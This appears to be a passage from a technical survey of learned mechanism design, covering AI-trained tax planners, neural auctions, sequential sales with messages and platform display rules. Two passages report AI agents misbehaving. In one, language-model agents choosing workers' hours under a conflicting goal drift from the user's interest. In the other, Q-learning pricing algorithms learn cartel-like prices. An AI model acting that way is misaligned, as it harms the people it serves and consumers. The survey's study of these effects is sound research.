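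$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

The marginal rate $\tau(z)$ depends on three inputs:

- $G(z)$ is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than $z$, on a scale where the population average is 1. If it is 0.2, a unit of money in their hands counts a fifth as much as a unit spread across everyone.
- $a(z)=zf(z)/(1-F(z))$ describes the income distribution. Here $f(z)$ is the density of people at income $z$, and $1-F(z)$ is the share of people who earn more. The ratio is high when many people face the weaker incentive and few pay the extra tax.
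- $e(z)$ is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which income rises when the share that workers keep of each extra unit rises by 1 percent.

With $G=0.2$, $a=2$ and $e=0.5$, the best marginal rate is $0.8/1.8$, or 44 percent. Raising the elasticity $e$ to 1 lowers the rate to 29 percent. The elasticity is also the hardest input to obtain, because economists have to infer it from how people reacted to different taxes.

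The formula assumes that everyone makes a single decision and that one person's response does not change what anyone else earns. In a real economy, people trade with one another and can move income from year to year.

### How the AI Economist trains a planner and workers

Stephan Zheng and co-authors developed *The AI Economist* between 2020 and 2022 to find tax schedules for economies in which those assumptions fail. Their main simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, places 4 or 10 workers on a grid, where they collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. Building a house earns a worker between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the worker's skill. Every action takes labour, and building takes ten times as much as moving one square.

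A worker with $C$ coins and accumulated labour $L$ has utility

$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L,\qquad \eta=0.23,$$

so each extra coin is worth a little less than the one before. The worker's reward at each step is the change in this utility.

An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner picks a marginal rate for each of seven fixed income brackets, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The planner observes incomes, possessions and market prices, but not skills. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides the revenue equally.

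The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which the researchers measured in two ways. The utilitarian measure averages the workers' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to income. The other multiplies productivity (the sum of all incomes) by equality, which is 0 when one worker has everything and 1 when all have the same. If two workers have 10 and 30 coins, equality is 0.5 and the score is 20. If a tax left each with 15, the score would rise to 30, even though total income fell by a quarter.

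Training both sides at once from the start would fail, because most actions cost effort and few earn money. Untrained workers who faced the full costs and high taxes would learn to do nothing. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* describes a gradual schedule that avoids this:

1. The workers learn without taxes for tens of millions of steps, while labour costs rise gradually to their full level.
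2. Taxes begin with a maximum rate of 10 percent, which rises to 100 percent over 27 million steps.
3. During this period, a strong entropy bonus keeps the planner's rates close to random, so the workers learn to respond to many different schedules.
4. The bonus weakens over 50 million steps. The planner begins to optimise after about 30 million, and both sides then learn together for the rest of a billion steps.

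If the bonus faded too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because it was learning from workers who still behaved badly. The workers also learn faster than the planner, with ten times as many network updates and three times the learning rate. The planner and the workers all use PPO. The workers share one network, which acts differently for each worker because its input includes that worker's skill and surroundings.

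### The one-period test

The researchers first tested the method in an economy close to the one Saez analysed. Each of 100 workers chooses once how many hours to work, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. In five training runs, the planner's tax rates closely matched Saez's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. Welfare was much lower both without taxes and under a simplified US federal schedule.

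The Saez schedule needs an elasticity, which the researchers chose by grid search, keeping the value that gave the highest welfare. The benchmark was therefore tuned to the same score that the planner was maximising. The match shows that two searches reached about the same result, which is weaker than confirming a prediction made in advance.

The benchmark could have been set without tuning, because the workers' utility function determines the elasticity. Utility is after-tax income minus $0.0005\,l^{3.5}$, so a worker facing marginal rate $\tau$ chooses hours $l$ where $(1-\tau)\nu=0.00175\,l^{2.5}$. Hours, and therefore income, are proportional to $(1-\tau)^{0.4}$, so the elasticity is 0.4 for every worker. Even with this value, a small gap could remain, because the welfare weights in the planner's score change with incomes, while Saez's derivation holds each person's weight fixed.

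### Results in Gather-Trade-Build

No formula gives the best tax in Gather-Trade-Build, so the researchers compared the planner with the same three alternatives. The main comparison used a map with four connected regions and ten training runs for each method. The table shows the planner's approximate advantage over the Saez schedule.

| Measure of welfare | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 8% | 2% |
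| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The planner also produced the highest average welfare in four other ten-worker settings, where water divided the map. In one of these, its lead in equality times productivity over the US schedule was not statistically significant.

With four workers, the learned schedule set the highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and low rates on lower and higher incomes. The most skilled worker transferred 46 percent more to the others than under the alternatives, and the less skilled workers earned 9 percent more from trade.

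The workers showed behaviour that nobody had programmed. Skilled workers bought materials and built houses, while the others gathered and sold. High earners also learned to game the tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50 percent on the first 100 coins and 10 percent above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays only 60. This lowers a worker's total tax when marginal rates fall as income rises, as they did under the Saez schedule in this economy. The researchers did not observe gaming under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. The learned schedule lost some revenue to gaming but still raised the most overall.

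Trade also violated the assumption that workers respond independently. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled worker paid it directly. That worker then bought fewer materials, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, a loss that Saez's formula does not include.

A standard regression of total income on tax rates gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the baseline Saez schedule produced the most welfare with an assumed elasticity of about 3. In the earlier numerical example, those values imply marginal rates of 31 and 12 percent. The researchers attribute much of the gap to interactions between workers. The regression used total income, so it included the lost output, but it did not account for part of the loss falling on the poorest workers, whose welfare counts most.

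The baseline used the better-performing elasticity, so a poor estimate did not handicap it. But it had only one tuned number, while the planner could set seven rates separately and change them every year. Some of the planner's advantage may come from that freedom. A simple search over seven fixed rates would have separated the effect of setting more rates from the effect of changing them every year.

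### Why the one-period match does not carry over

In the one-period economy, a worker has to learn only one number, the best hours for a given tax. In Gather-Trade-Build, a worker makes 1,000 decisions that depend on the map, the market and the other workers. Agreement with Saez in the one-period economy shows that the training procedure can work when best responses are easy to learn. It does not show that workers in Gather-Trade-Build reach their best responses, or that the planner finds the best schedule if they do.

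The Saez schedule is not the best one in the complex economy, so a schedule that improves on it by 8 percent could still be far from the optimum.

Repeated training runs produced fairly consistent schedules. The median distance between two learned schedules was 0.15 within a setting, compared with 0.57 between settings. If the differences were spread evenly over the seven brackets, these distances would be about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket. But every run used the same curriculum, which could lead them all to the same inferior schedule. Rawat notes that in studies of this kind, the starting point determines which of the possible equilibria is reached, but the studies don't test how much it matters.

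### Objections and replies

*Oracles & Followers* raises the main theoretical objection, which is that the planner learns from workers who have not converged, so nothing guarantees a Stackelberg equilibrium. The researchers respond on practical grounds that the gradual schedule prepares the workers and that training settles on higher welfare than the baselines. However, the reported welfare figures are averages over the last training episodes, so they cover only workers who learned alongside the planner. Freezing the planner and training new workers against it would show whether the gains last.

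Critics also question how well results from such a small economy apply to a real one. The simulation has at most ten workers, who cannot hide income, emigrate or retire. Rawat calls the results "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare measure and on which responses the simulation allows.

The researchers agree that the schedules are not ready for real use, and call for larger simulations calibrated to data. They defend rational workers as a reasonable starting point for taxation, where the stakes are high and people face the same decision repeatedly. They also argue that the method avoids the Lucas critique, the objection that patterns in past data may break down when policy changes, because their workers adapt to each new policy. This helps only if real people would adapt the same way. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) stress in *Deep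 mechanism design* that the validity of such results depends on how plausible the model is and how well it fits the data. David Parkes, one of the AI Economist's creators, co-wrote that review.

The original 2020 version of *The AI Economist* tested its learned tax on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In simulation, the learned tax had improved the main measure, the balance of equality and productivity, by 16 percent over the Saez tax. With human participants, that advantage did not carry over and the two taxes achieved a similar balance, although the learned one did better on the utilitarian measure. The result is still encouraging, because the researchers had not adjusted the learned tax for people.

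The schedules are also hard to explain. The 2020 version learned a higher top rate than the baselines, while the 2022 version set its highest rates on middle incomes. The researchers say they cannot explain the later schedules intuitively, and suggest that simpler taxes may produce less welfare. A government would have trouble defending a schedule that it couldn't explain.

### Larger and more realistic populations

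Later simulations have many more workers and use real data. TaxAI (Mi et al., 2024) is based on a standard model in which households save to protect themselves against unpredictable income. The government learns how much to spend and how to tax income, wealth and consumption. According to Rawat, TaxAI uses US data and can include up to 10,000 households. Seven multi-agent learning methods produced higher welfare than a genetic algorithm and a dynamic-programming baseline, and the households again learned to avoid tax.

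In 2025, Mi and co-authors applied a Stackelberg method to 1,000 households in the same simulation. Like Corecco and colleagues, they represented the population by its overall distribution. Households' possible gain from deviating shrank during training, which is evidence of an approximate equilibrium. The AI Economist's results include no such evidence. Output per person under the learned policy was four times that under the Saez schedule and 19 times that under the 2022 US schedule.

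Differences of that size are hard to believe as forecasts. If a simulated economy produces 19 times as much under a different tax, the simulation probably behaves badly under the US schedule. Output per person is also the wrong measure for comparing Saez's formula with another policy, because the formula maximises welfare, not output.

Other researchers have used these simulations as test beds. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new planner in the AI Economist's four-worker economy. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds to TaxAI a universal basic income that the government learns together with its taxes. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) extends learned taxation to several groups.

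### The LLM Economist

Language models can play both the workers and the planner without updating their weights. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to simulate 100 workers and a planner. The program adds past choices and their results to each prompt, and the models use this record to make better choices.

Each worker gets a skill level, drawn from a distribution that matches US census data on incomes, and a short biography, which might describe a teacher who supports public services or an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. The worker chooses how many hours to work each week, from 0 to 100. Once per tax year, the planner can change the rate in each US tax bracket by up to 20 percentage points.

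In one setting, workers have a standard utility function. In the other, a worker also suffers a penalty when the language model judges that someone with the worker's biography would be dissatisfied with the tax. The researchers set the penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket halves the worker's utility.

The workers needed time to adapt, so the planner did better with longer tax years. It reached 62 percent of the best welfare with tax years of 8 steps, 85 percent with 64 and 90 percent with 128. Years longer than 128 steps brought no further improvement, which is consistent with the workers no longer gaining from new adjustments after about 120 steps.

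The planner's tax schedule did worse than the one labelled Saez, although the abstract states that the planner improves on Saez. In the setting with dissatisfaction, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over US rates, compared with 114 percent for the Saez schedule. The Saez schedule also did better in the setting with standard utility and three brackets. Karten and colleagues put the planner within 10 to 35 percent of the Saez result across both settings.

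In the seven-bracket comparison, the schedule labeled "Saez" came from a local search. The researchers could not estimate a single elasticity, so they tried small changes to the planner's learned schedule and kept the best one. The result shows that the planner had missed an improvement of about 10 percent close to its own schedule, but it is little evidence of how the planner compares with Saez's theory.

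The gain of 93 percent over US rates is also hard to interpret. Removing a penalty that halves a worker's utility would double it, so much of the gain may come from taxes that better suit the attitudes in the biographies. Karten and colleagues also divide each worker's utility by that worker's pre-tax income and sum the results. Unlike the AI Economist's weights, these weights do not have a fixed sum, so measured welfare can rise when everyone earns less. For example, suppose an untaxed worker's utility is $2(\sqrt z-1)$, ignoring the cost of effort. If income falls from 100 to 25, utility falls from 18 to 8, but utility divided by income rises from 0.18 to 0.32. The researchers report that the distribution of pre-tax income stayed stable, so this may not have happened in their runs, but a harmful policy could still raise measured welfare.

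In another setup, the workers elected the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the winner's policy.

*TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model as the planner, and reports a better outcome than Saez's formula and two other tax systems. The conflicting results for language-model planners are not surprising, because each study uses its own economy and its own version of Saez's formula.

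### When an AI agent chooses the hours

Saez's formula assumes that workers choose their own hours well. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) ask what happens when an AI agent, perhaps one controlled by a work platform, chooses for them. A tax that reduces hours also makes people better off if the agent has them working more than they would like, but it does additional harm if the agent has them working too little. Incomes and elasticities can be the same in both cases, so the government cannot use them to tell which case it faces.

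Their condition for the best tax adds a term $\chi$, the social value of the mistake in hours per unit of income. It is negative when people work too much. In the notation of Saez's formula, the condition becomes

$$1-G=\frac{\tau+\chi}{1-\tau}\,a\,e .$$

With the earlier values of $G=0.2$, $a=2$ and $e=0.5$, the best rate is 44 percent when the agent chooses as the worker would. It rises to 50 percent if $\chi=-0.1$ and falls to 39 percent if $\chi=0.1$.

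Zhang and colleagues then compared five language models in 4,500 runs. Each model chose from a list of options showing weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet needs, fatigue and an overall score. When told only to serve the user, the models picked the highest-scoring option in every run. When also given a conflicting goal, Claude mostly still picked that option, GLM usually picked one with a lower income, GPT-mini usually picked one with a higher income, and Qwen varied in both directions. The models agreed much less with the intended ranking when they received a formula instead of calculated scores.

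Although these models were acting on behalf of workers rather than imitating them, the result matters for simulations such as the LLM Economist, which uses the same language model for every worker in its main experiments. A different model might respond differently to the same tax, and the planner would then learn a different schedule.

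## Auctions, sales procedures and platform rules

A seller who runs an auction has the same problem as a government that cannot see skill, because each bidder knows what an item is worth to it and the seller does not. The seller is the principal and the bidders are the agents. In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out the auction with the highest expected revenue for a single item. If two bidders' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the seller should sell to the higher bidder only if that bid is at least 0.5, and charge either the other bid or 0.5, whichever is larger. This earns 5/12, or about 0.417, on average.

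The best truthful auction for two items and several bidders has a known formula only when each value can take one of two levels. Auctions that link the two items earn more than the 0.833 the seller would earn by selling them separately with Myerson's rule.

In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having a computer design a mechanism for each problem, an approach they called automated mechanism design. They used linear programs with a separate allocation and payment for every combination of values. These programs soon become too large. With two bidders, three items and five possible values for each item, there are 15,625 combinations, which require about 125,000 variables and almost four million truthfulness constraints. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), Dütting, Feng and colleagues needed 69 hours to solve this program, and the grid of five values was so coarse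 that the resulting auction sometimes charged bidders more than their items were worth to them. Their neural network, RegretNet, took about nine hours and avoided that problem.

### Training an auction against misreports

RegretNet has two parts, and both take all the bids as input. One part gives the probability that each bidder gets each item. The other gives each bidder's payment as a fraction of what it bid for those items, so an honest bidder never expects a loss. Nothing in the network makes honesty the best choice. Training instead penalises regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting its values:

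$$\text{rgt}_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v_i'}\,u_i\big(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})\big)-u_i\big(v_i;(v_i,v_{-i})\big)\Big].$$

Here $u_i$ is bidder $i$'s payoff, $v_i$ its true values, $v_i'$ a false report and $v_{-i}$ the other bidders' values. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of random values for all bidders.
2. For each bidder, start from a false report and improve it with 25 gradient steps that raise the bidder's payoff.
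3. Estimate regret from the false reports found in this way.
4. Adjust the network to raise revenue minus a penalty on regret.
5. From time to time, increase the penalty for bidders that still have regret.

Dütting and colleagues checked the method on five problems with one bidder and two items, for which economists had already derived the best truthful auction.

| What the bidder wants | Distribution of values | Best truthful revenue | RegretNet |
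|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | Each from 0 to 1 | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Both items | 4 to 16 and 4 to 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Both items | Each from 0 to 1, with a sum of at most 1 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| One item only | Each from 0 to 1 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| One item only | Each from 2 to 3 | 2.137 | 2.137 |

The learned allocations closely matched the theoretical ones. In two cases, RegretNet earned slightly more than the best truthful auction. Dütting and colleagues attribute this to the small remaining regret, but sampling error in a test on 10,000 random bidders could also produce a difference of about this size.

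### Why a nearly truthful auction can mislead

Even when regret is very small, the overstatement of revenue can be much larger. Suppose a single buyer's value $v$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller asks for a report $r$, hands over the item with probability $r$, and charges $r^2/2$. The buyer's payoff, $vr-r^2/2$, is highest at $r=v$, so the buyer does best by reporting truthfully, and the seller earns 0.167 on average.

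Now the seller adds 0.04 to the probability and $0.04r$ to the charge. An honest buyer is as well off as before, and revenue rises by about 0.02, or 12 percent. But the buyer can gain 0.0008 by reporting 0.04 less than its true value, and the seller then loses all of the extra revenue. A tiny gain for the buyer can cause a much larger loss for the seller, as with an agent that is almost indifferent between working and shirking.

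The designer also decides how much regret to tolerate. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) notes that RegretNet's penalty settings control the trade-off between revenue and regret. For two bidders and two items with values from 0 to 1, the original experiments gave a revenue of 0.878, while later papers report 0.908 for the same method. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) prove that no truthful auction can earn more than 0.892 in this problem. A truthful auction therefore could not earn 0.908, even though the measured regret at that revenue was only about 0.001.

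### Auctions that are truthful by construction

Later designs make truthful bidding optimal whatever the network has learned. In *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024), a network takes only the other bidders' bids as input and produces a menu of bundles with prices for each bidder. The bidder then receives the option that is best for it according to its own bid. Because that bid cannot change the menu, a false bid can never get the bidder a better option than a truthful one.

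The difficulty is that two bidders may choose the same item. In a one-item auction, offering each bidder the item at the other's bid avoids this, because only the higher bidder wants to buy. If the network instead offered it at 90 percent of the other's bid, bidders with values of 0.60 and 0.58 would face prices of 0.522 and 0.54, and both would buy.

Training penalises selling the same item twice but does not eliminate it. After training, Wang and colleagues raise some prices until the bidders' choices are compatible. They find these prices by solving a series of optimisation problems on a grid of values, with a safety margin large enough to cover all the values between grid points. The final auction is exactly truthful and never sells an item twice.

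The table compares revenue for two bidders and two items, with all values uniform from 0 to 1.

| Auction | Exactly truthful? | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Separate second-price auctions | Yes | 0.667 |
| Separate auctions by Myerson's rule | Yes | 0.833 |
| AMenuNet, a learned auction from a restricted truthful family | Yes | 0.863 |
| GemNet | Yes | 0.878 |
| Upper bound for any truthful auction | | 0.892 |
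| RegretNet, as later papers report it | No | 0.908 |

GemNet also almost exactly recovered the known formula for multi-bidder auctions with two-level values. Wang and colleagues tested it with up to eight bidders and ten items, and it earned more than AMenuNet in every setting.

### How close the learned auctions are to the best one

GemNet's revenue is a lower bound on what the best truthful auction can earn. Jiang and colleagues derive an upper bound from the dual of the linear program. They give each truthfulness constraint a weight of zero or more. For each set of values a bidder could have, the total weight leaving it must equal its probability plus the weight arriving from other sets of values. The payments then cancel out, leaving an upper limit on the revenue of every truthful auction.

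A neural network sets the weights, and its structure guarantees that they balance, so the bound remains valid even if poor training makes it loose. In all seven cases with two-level values and a known formula, the bound matched the true optimum to four decimal places.

For two bidders and two items, Jiang and colleagues measured GemNet's revenue at 0.876, within 1.8 percent of the bound. With three bidders, GemNet earned 1.079 and the bound was 1.120, a gap of 3.7 percent. RegretNet's 1.111 is also below that bound, so it remains unclear whether a truthful auction could earn as much. GemNet may be closer to the optimum than these gaps suggest, because the two-bidder bound was still falling as the grid became finer, from 0.944 with ten levels per value to 0.892 with fifty. The guarantee applies to uniform values. For another distribution, the researchers report a bound only for the grid version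 of the problem.

Most of this work assumes that bidders' values are independent. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) allows them to be correlated. Its auctions had an average revenue gap of 0.67 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for a standard auction with the best reserve price. RegretNet remains a common baseline, and the paper includes a version of it modified to be fully truthful.

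### Selling through a sequence of offers

These auctions require each bidder to report all its values and the seller to compute an allocation from them. Many sales are simpler. In a sequential price mechanism, for example, the seller visits buyers one at a time and makes each a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because the seller will not come back with a lower price, a buyer does best to accept if the price is below its value and refuse otherwise, whatever the other buyers do.

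Choosing the offers is a reinforcement learning problem. The state records which buyers and items remain and what the seller has learned so far. An action is the next buyer to visit and the price to offer. The buyer's answer determines the next state, and the reward depends on the final allocation. Gianluca Brero and co-authors trained sellers this way in 2021.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a seller of one item who wants to maximise social welfare instead of revenue. Welfare is the value of the item to whoever gets it, or zero if it stays unsold. Payments only move money between the parties, so they affect welfare only by changing who gets the item.

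In the main example, buyer 1 values the item at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 with probability 0.2. Buyer 2 values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. A seller who knew both values would always give the item to the buyer with the higher value, which gives an average welfare of 0.440.

Without that knowledge, the seller does best to offer the item to buyer 2 at a price of 0.2 and, if buyer 2 refuses, to give it to buyer 1 for nothing. The item goes to the wrong buyer only when buyer 1 values it at 1 and buyer 2 at 0.4, which makes welfare 0.4 instead of 1. These values occur one time in ten, so average welfare is 0.06 lower, at 0.380. Offering the item to buyer 1 first is worse. At a price of zero, buyer 1 always accepts, and average welfare is 0.36. At a price of 0.5, buyer 1 accepts only when its value is 1, but the item goes unsold if both buyers have low values, and the average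 is again 0.36.

### Letting buyers send a message first

The seller's difficulty is that it must make the first offer before it has learned anything. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore add a round of messages. Each buyer sends one of two labels, and the seller sets the order and prices in light of both. The labels have no fixed meaning, but suppose that each buyer sends L when its value is low and H when it is high. The seller then commits to these first offers:

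| Buyer 1's label | Buyer 2's label | First offer |
|---|---|---|
| L or H | L | Buyer 1 at a price of 0 |
| L | H | Buyer 2 at a price of 0.2 |
| H | H | Buyer 1 at a price of 0.4 |

If the first buyer refuses, the other can have the item for free. With accurate labels, the item always goes to the buyer who values it most, and welfare reaches the full 0.440.

Accepting or refusing an offer is still simple, but choosing a label is not, because the label affects the price. The seller must check that no buyer would do better by switching. Take buyer 1 with a value of 1. If it sends H, it gets the item for nothing half the time and for 0.4 the other half, for an average payoff of 0.80. If it sends L, it gets the item for nothing when buyer 2's value is low but loses it when buyer 2's value is high, so its average payoff is 0.50. The same calculation for all four cases gives:

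| Buyer | Value | Payoff with the accurate label | Payoff with the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

No type gains by switching. This remains true even if each buyer knows the other's value when it chooses its label.

Two of the types are indifferent about which label they send. The risk from this is small here, whereas in a contract it could cause the principal a large loss. If buyer 1 sent H with a value of 0.2, it would refuse the offer at 0.4 whenever buyer 2's value was high, and buyer 2 would then take the item as intended. If buyer 2 sent H with a value of 0, it would refuse the offer at 0.2, and the item would go to buyer 1. Welfare falls only if both types send the wrong label, because the item can then go unsold.

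### Learning the prices and the meaning of the labels

A learned seller does not start with such a table. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained one with PPO in the Stackelberg POMDP, where the buyers adapt to each candidate mechanism before the sale used to score it.

The buyers adapt by multiplicative weights. Each type of buyer starts with equal weight on both labels and chooses each label with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it multiplies each label's weight by 1.1 raised to the payoff the label would have earned. If H would have earned 0.3 more than L, the weight on H grows by about 3 percent relative to L. Over many rounds, most of the weight moves to the better label.

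The buyers stop adapting once no type could gain more than 0.05 on average by switching to a fixed label. This standard is loose, because one type expects a payoff of only 0.10 and messages add at most 0.06 to welfare. The researchers report that the buyers' responses often met stricter conditions.

Besides the example with two types per buyer, the experiments also covered three to six types, with values evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and equally likely. The buyers still had only two labels. Each setting had 25 training runs of 10,000 episodes, with an evaluation every 200.

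| Types per buyer | Efficient welfare | Best without messages | Learned, best checkpoint | Efficient at best checkpoint | Efficient at final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4400 | 0.3800 | 0.4400 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.7222 | 0.6667 | 0.7222 | 100% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.7083 | 0.6667 | 0.7058 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7000 | 0.6500 | 0.6896 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.6944 | 0.6500 | 0.6838 | 0% | 0% |

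The welfare figures for the learned mechanisms are averaged over the best checkpoint from each run, and the last two columns show the share of runs that reached efficient welfare. In every setting, all 25 runs beat the exact optimum for a seller without messages. Even with six types, the learned mechanisms gained about three quarters of the welfare that such a seller leaves unrealised.

The researchers computed welfare exactly, over every combination of values, so picking the best checkpoint is less likely than usual to overstate the method's performance by selecting a lucky score. A designer could save the best mechanism and use it. However, training did not reliably preserve the efficient mechanisms it produced. With five types, five of the 25 runs reached an efficient mechanism at some point during training, but none ended with one.

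It is unclear whether the six-type runs fell short because of the training or because the target was unattainable. Two labels can carry enough information for an efficient sale. For instance, buyer 1 could report whether its value is at one of the two extremes, and buyer 2 whether its value is one of the middle two. With suitable prices, the item would then always go to the buyer who values it more. But the buyers might not want to use the labels this way, and the researchers do not report the highest welfare achievable with strategic buyers.

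### Choosing which sellers to display

An online platform often influences prices without setting them, by deciding which sellers its customers see. This influence matters more when sellers use pricing algorithms. In simulations from 2020, Calvano and co-authors found that sellers using Q-learning can learn to keep prices high, as a cartel would, without being programmed to. Johnson and co-authors showed in 2023 how a platform can encourage competition by steering customers towards cheaper sellers.

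Gerstgrasser and colleagues add the complication that the platform does not know the sellers' costs. Two sellers repeatedly choose among 15 prices from 1.0 to 2.1. Both have the same cost per unit, either 1.0 or 1.5 with equal probability. The platform sees the two prices and displays both sellers, only the cheaper one, or neither. It commits in advance to a decision for every pair of prices.

The platform wants to maximise consumer surplus, the benefit that customers get from the displayed products after paying for them:

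$$U=0.25\,\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ \text{displayed}}e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is seller $i$'s price. Surplus rises when prices fall, and also when customers have more choice. If both sellers charge 1.55, surplus is 0.643 with both on display and 0.488 with only one. A single seller would have to charge about 1.38 to make up for the lost choice. The ideal rule therefore uses the threat of exclusion to lower prices but seldom has to carry it out.

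Both sellers start learning from scratch for each rule the platform tries. Each keeps a Q-table with a value for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous round. The sellers learn until neither has changed its preferred prices for 100,000 rounds in a row. The program then freezes their policies and measures average surplus over the cycle of prices they settle into. It repeats the whole process for each of the two costs, so a training run that tries 10,000 rules trains sellers 20,000 times.

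### A simple rule against 25 learned ones

The simplest alternative is a fixed cap, where the platform displays every seller that charges no more than a certain price. The best cap was 1.55, the lowest available price that covers the higher cost. Low-cost sellers then charge 1.55 too, so surplus is 0.643 at either cost. If the platform knew that costs were low, it could set the cap at about 1.08, which would raise surplus to about 1.10 if the sellers charged that price.

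The researchers also designed a rule by hand, with a floor of about 1.31 and the same cap of 1.55:

- If both prices are at or below the floor, the platform displays both sellers.
- If at least one price is within the cap but not both are at or below the floor, it displays only the cheaper seller, or both if they tie.
- If both prices are above the cap, it displays neither.

The floor and the cap were chosen by testing all 120 possible pairs, while PPO selected from about $7\times10^{51}$ possible display rules. The table gives consumer surplus in tests with 25 new pairs of sellers at each cost.

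| Display rule | Cost 1.0 | Cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Hand-designed rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |
| PPO, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| PPO, median of 25 runs | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

On average, PPO's rules raised surplus by 8.4 percent over the fixed cap, but the simple hand-designed rule beat PPO's mean by 0.038, a statistically significant difference. The random search did badly with the same number of seller trainings as one PPO run, so PPO was learning something about which rules work. Knowing the right form for the rule helped more, because it cut the search to 120 candidates.

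The 25 PPO runs also fall into two groups. Twenty scored between 0.646 and 0.755, better than the fixed price cap, and the other five scored between about 0.538 and 0.579, worse than the cap. These five low scores bring PPO's mean well below the hand-designed rule, although its median is slightly above it. A platform that trained only once would have a one-in-five chance of getting a rule worse than the fixed cap.

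Training many times and choosing the best run in a separate test reduces that risk. The run the researchers chose this way scored 0.755 against fresh sellers, and five other runs matched it. That score is 2.6 percent better than the hand-designed rule's, but finding the run took 25 training runs and half a million seller trainings.

### Why one learned rule steered sellers more reliably

The rule from seed 801 and the hand-designed rule steer sellers toward the same prices. At the high cost, both rules led every pair of sellers to charge 1.55. This is the lowest available price above the cost, so a seller that cuts its price makes a loss, and one that raises it is no longer shown to buyers.

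At the low cost, the target is 1.31 for both sellers, and each then earns 0.152 per round. A seller that cuts its price to the next level down, 1.24, attracts more customers but earns only 0.133, and one that raises its price is excluded. Customers would prefer both sellers to charge 1.08, but those prices would not last because either seller could raise its price to 1.31, stay on display, and more than double its profit from 0.039 to 0.087.

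Low-cost sellers reached the target more often under the learned rule, where all 25 pairs settled at 1.31. Under the hand-designed rule, 20 pairs settled at 1.31, two at 1.47 and three at 1.55. The five pairs that settled above 1.31 account for the whole difference in average surplus between the two rules.

The rules make the same decision when the two prices are equal, so they no longer differ once both sellers reach the target. They differ in 70 of the 210 cases with unequal prices. Sellers meet many such cases while still trying out prices, and the profits they earn there shape their Q-tables. The learned rule therefore seems to have gained its advantage by changing what sellers experience before they reach the target. PPO could discover this because it trained against Q-learning sellers, whereas an analysis of equilibrium prices would not have revealed it. The advantage may not carry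 over to sellers that learn in another way, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not test.

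## When learning agents depart from the predicted response

In an exact solution, the agent picks the action that pays best under the current contract. The Q-learning sellers on the platform behaved differently, because their experience of earlier prices influenced the prices they settled on. Past payments affect the current choices of any agent that learns. This misleads a principal during training when, for example, an agent keeps working for a payment that has become too low. In practice, a principal that meets such an agent can cut the payment on purpose and profit until the agent adjusts.

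### Agents without regret

How much the principal can gain depends on how the agent learns. Researchers usually assume that the agent has little regret, which here means the agent's own regret about its past actions. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it per round as

$$\text{average regret}=\max_a\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big[u_t(a)-u_t(a_t)\big],$$

where $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the agent took. The formula compares the agent's record with the best single action in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm brings this difference down to zero as the rounds go by, whatever the payoffs are.

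An agent that always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far can have high regret. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round the leading one earns nothing while the other earns a payoff. The agent ends with nothing, although sticking to either action would have earned a payoff in half the rounds. Every deterministic rule has this weakness, so a no-regret agent has to randomise. Multiplicative weights, the rule the buyers used to choose their labels, is randomised. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, its expected regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.021 per round.

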